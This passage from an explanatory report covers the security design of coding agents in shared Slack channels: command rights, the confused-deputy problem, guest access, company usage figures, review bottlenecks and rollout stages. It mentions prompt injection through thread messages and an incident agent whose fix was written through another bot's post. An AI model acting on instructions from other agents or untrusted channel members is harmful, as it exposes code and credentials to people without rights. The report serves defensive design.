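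Larger companies can let product teams run their own channels. On its Enterprise plan, Anthropic lets an administrator name a "channel manager", who can add repositories, write instructions and manage credentials for one channel. This lets someone who knows the work make those decisions. That person could also attach a credential that grants too much access, so the security team still needs to limit which credentials exist.

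### Who can command an agent in a shared channel

A Slack thread may include people with very different rights. GitHub (2026) expanded Copilot in Slack in August, and Claude Tag is in public beta. Their current rules treat the people in Dana's thread differently:

| Person in the thread | Copilot in Slack | Claude Tag, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, who can change the payments code | Can start and steer the task | Can command Claude |
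| Sam, who has no access to the code | Can only add context | Can command Claude, with the same access as Dana |
| A contractor with a guest account | Can't start or steer | Claude is off while a guest is in the channel |
| Someone from Lee's company, in a channel both companies share | Can't start or steer | Claude doesn't answer |

Copilot changes code only for users with write access to every repository in the session, so Sam can't use it to change code. But Copilot uses all the messages in the conversation, so anyone in it can still influence a change that someone else requests, and the risk of prompt injection is no lower.

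Claude Tag is more open. An administrator can restrict it to people in the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to certain roles. If someone excluded by the restriction replies in a thread that another person started, Claude receives the reply only as context. The restriction applies only to messages that people send themselves. Anthropic says Claude can still reply to a post from another app or bot that mentions it. Clinton's incident agent got its fix written through such a post, which is why the write job in Lee's task removes mentions of other agents.

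#### Whose rights apply when several people speak

Cursor, a coding tool, ties each agent to one person. The agent reads the whole Slack thread, but only its owner can give it further instructions. According to a reply in *Enabling non-github users access cloud agent from Slack*, a thread on the company's forum, the agent uses the identity of whoever triggered it. This arrangement is clear, but it loses much of the benefit of working in a shared channel.

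Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that an agent shouldn't act as an individual user when it works with a group. If three engineers and a product manager debug a problem together, no one person's permissions are right for the whole session, and the agent may keep working after the person who asked has logged off. Claude Tag therefore uses accounts that an administrator attaches to the channel, and everyone who can command Claude there gets the same access. This prevents people from using a shared channel to reach someone's private documents.

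The drawback is the confused deputy problem. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a product manager who uses Claude to trigger a deployment rollback. Tenable, a security company, notes that anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces and then use whatever the administrator attached to it. Anthropic's documentation gives the same warning and advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

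Asana, which makes project management software, instead limits its AI Teammates to permissions that both the agent and the user have (Prusty, 2026, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*). This is the intersection rule from delegated access, and it would stop the product manager's rollback. It can also make the agent less helpful to the people with the fewest permissions, who may have the most questions. Anthropic plans to add a similar check of the requester's permissions to Claude Tag.

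For Lee's task, the overlap is the safer choice. If Sam writes "could you also check the refunds system?" after Dana has started the task, the agent should treat the message as information until someone with the right access requests the check. A new request should get its own task token, because adding Sam's rights to Dana's would give the agent more access than either person has.

Claude Tag already does part of this for personal tools. If Dana asks Claude in a channel to find a free slot in her calendar, Claude can use her own connection after she agrees. Access limits prevent Claude from using that connection for other people's requests. Anthropic also designed Claude to treat those people's messages as information, but this protection depends on the model behaving as designed.

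The reply can still reach people who shouldn't see it. Claude Tag can check results from personal tools for sensitive content before posting them, but the check doesn't cover whether others in the channel have the same access as the requester. Dana can choose to review each result before it is posted. In a channel where people have different access, a rule that compares who can read the thread with who can read the source would be more reliable.

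Clinton objects to delegated identity for a different reason. He says accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's identity in systems the person isn't watching, and that everything Anthropic deploys uses either a single-purpose service account or a human credential. Logging both names partly answers this objection, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what build-fixer does after Dana goes home. That responsibility should fall to the agent's named owner.

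The Cloud Security Alliance notes that, as with any shared service account, the logs of connected systems don't show who made a request. But Claude Tag's pull requests link back to the Slack thread, so a reviewer can find the request there. When Claude joins a channel through a suggestion or a naming rule, Slack's log shows that the Claude app joined, but not who or what caused it.

#### Guests and other companies

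An administrator can turn Claude Tag on for channels with guests. The cautious setting, "Channel only", removes everything Claude inherits from the wider workspace, including repositories, instructions and shared memory. If a guest joins during a task, Claude restarts the conversation with this reduced access the next time a workspace member writes. Guests can't approve permission requests.

But they can give Claude instructions and use whatever an administrator attached directly to that channel. The same applies to another company's staff in a Slack Connect channel, which two companies share. If the payments repository is attached to such a channel, Lee's colleagues could ask Claude about the code. They could also have Claude change the channel's notes, which it may rely on later. Before sharing a channel, an administrator should therefore check its notes and everything attached to it.

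Stilla's agents can't post a message in a Slack Connect channel until a person accepts it. A product team could apply the same rule to build-fixer, because a post in a channel shared with another company is effectively an external email.

### What companies report about their own agents

Stripe's system is the closest published match to Lee's task. A typical run starts with a Slack message and produces a pull request for a person to review. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests each week, none containing human-written code. The agents work in cloud machines that Stripe originally built for its engineers. These machines have no real user data, production services or open network access, so Stripe lets the agents run without confirmation prompts. A separate control blocks destructive tool calls.

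These unattended agents do only a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports over 57,000 pull requests created with AI assistance in March 2026, when the unattended agents were shipping just over 1,000 a week. Most of the rest presumably came from engineers working alongside AI tools, which may be less isolated.

Shopify allows its agent River to work only in public channels, never in direct messages. In one 30-day period, River ran 59,918 sessions in 5,170 channels and co-wrote 3,536 merged pull requests, about one in eight merges across the company. River ran about 17 sessions for every merged change, so it probably spent most of them answering questions or investigating problems. Limits on what such an agent can read may therefore matter more than limits on what it can merge.

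Public channels let colleagues correct River and learn from its work, and they make odd behaviour easier to spot. Shopify also uses the transcripts to improve River's instructions. But every employee can read the results, so a company that handles customer complaints this way would need to keep names and account details out of the thread, or use a private channel and lose some of the benefit.

Review load is the main problem in several accounts. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers at the software company Assembled felt much faster with coding agents but merged only slightly more work. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and some engineers had dozens of pull requests waiting. A team in Google's Office of the CTO also found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

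More merges can mean more incidents. At the monitoring company Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and AI wrote at least 82.6% of new code by June 2026. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* says incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Each change was therefore about as risky as before, but the people on call had more incidents to handle.

Reviewers also reject a lot of work. Over ten months, Microsoft's .NET team received 878 pull requests from GitHub's coding agent in its main runtime repository and merged 535 of them, or 61%. Some of the others may still have been open, so the rejection rate could be lower than 39%.

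If each engineer on a team of ten starts three agent tasks a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the team spends 7.5 hours a day on review, about one person's working day. If nobody plans for that time, the merge approval in Lee's task becomes a formality. A limit on open agent pull requests would at least make the shortage of review time visible.

Some companies have automated part of code review. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often several hours across internal projects. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that the company built into its pipeline. Atlassian says its own AI reviewer, which it also sells, shortened the time to complete a pull request by 30.8%. Assembled goes further and lets an automated reviewer approve low-risk changes.

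Automatic approval is risky for Lee's ticket, even if the change is only three lines long, because a stranger's email influenced it. A sensible rule would allow automatic approval only when the agent has read no untrusted content and the change affects nothing sensitive. The "sources" entry in the log shows what the agent read, and the code-owners file can show whether the change affects anything sensitive.

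### A rollout for ten people and for a large company

Before teams expand an agent's access, OpenAI wants them to confirm that they understand the new authority, that someone has approved it, and that they can still monitor the agent and recover from mistakes. Anthropic's advice is less consistent. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* says that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start and reduce it later, but it also recommends starting with a basic profile in a few channels. Starting with a basic profile suits a team that has not yet learned what its agent does.

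| Stage | Team of ten | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the agents people already use and name one person responsible | Do the same in every department and give each agent an owner |
| 2 | Protect the main branch, then give the agent its own account, one repository and one channel | Connect agents to single sign-on, the secret store and the central security log |
| 3 | Add single tickets and a database copy with sensitive fields hidden | Pilot with one product team and practise stopping the agent |
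| 4 | Add email drafts that a person sends | Add a shared gateway and tool registry, then email drafts |
| 5 | Review a month of logs before adding another repository | Let product teams manage their own channels within company limits |

The small team can leave out its own gateway, policy engine and identity system if it buys an agent that runs in the vendor's sandbox. It can set most of the agent's limits in the repository, database and mailbox. It probably doesn't need a central security log if someone reads the vendor's log each week. It still needs the separate account, the protected branch and a tested way to stop the agent, because these take little time to set up and a small team has fewer people to notice a mistake.

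A large company needs the shared systems but can build them once and reuse them for each agent. At Shopify, a new agent is a bundle of instructions, skills and sandbox rules on a common platform. Stripe keeps nearly 500 tools on one internal server and gives each agent a small selection. A large company can also skip approvals for routine internal steps once its sandbox and permissions limit the harm an agent can do. Strictly separating untrusted text may be worthwhile only for narrow, repetitive jobs such as paying invoices.

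Both should check that a pilot is as small as they think. An administrator can limit Claude Tag to one channel by switching it off everywhere and then on in that channel, but one-to-one direct messages need a separate setting. Any member can remove Claude from a channel with a command, but another member can add it back. The administrator's switch keeps it silent even if someone invites it again, so the person on call needs to be able to quickly reach someone who can use that switch.

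### When the approved route is too slow

The usual objection, which OpenAI also raises, is that people will go around these controls. Clinton says most unapproved use starts because the approved path is slow. At Anthropic, compliance staff who weren't engineers built their own agents for jobs such as answering security questionnaires, on an internal platform where the security team could see the agents.

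On the Cursor forum, a customer wanted colleagues without GitHub accounts to be able to use Slack to ask the agent about code. The reply said that each person needs their own GitHub login, then suggested building an intermediate layer that would get around this requirement. Such a layer could easily become a shared service account that nobody in security has reviewed, even though the customer asked only for read access.

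This objection is strongest against approvals and slow access requests, and weaker against isolation, which can make work faster. Stripe's engineers get a fresh machine within 10 seconds, and the agent never interrupts them for permission. Neither OpenAI nor Clinton gives figures for how many people friction drives away, so a team should ask its own engineers which step they avoid and why.

A person should still approve the merge and send the external email, even if people complain about these rules. The team can make both steps quicker by keeping changes small and showing Sam the customer's record beside the draft. Requests for new access also need quick answers. If Dana has to wait three days for permission to read the currency library, she could instead finish the fix in ten minutes with an agent on her own laptop. The platform team's on-call engineer could grant her read access to that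 one library for the rest of the day.
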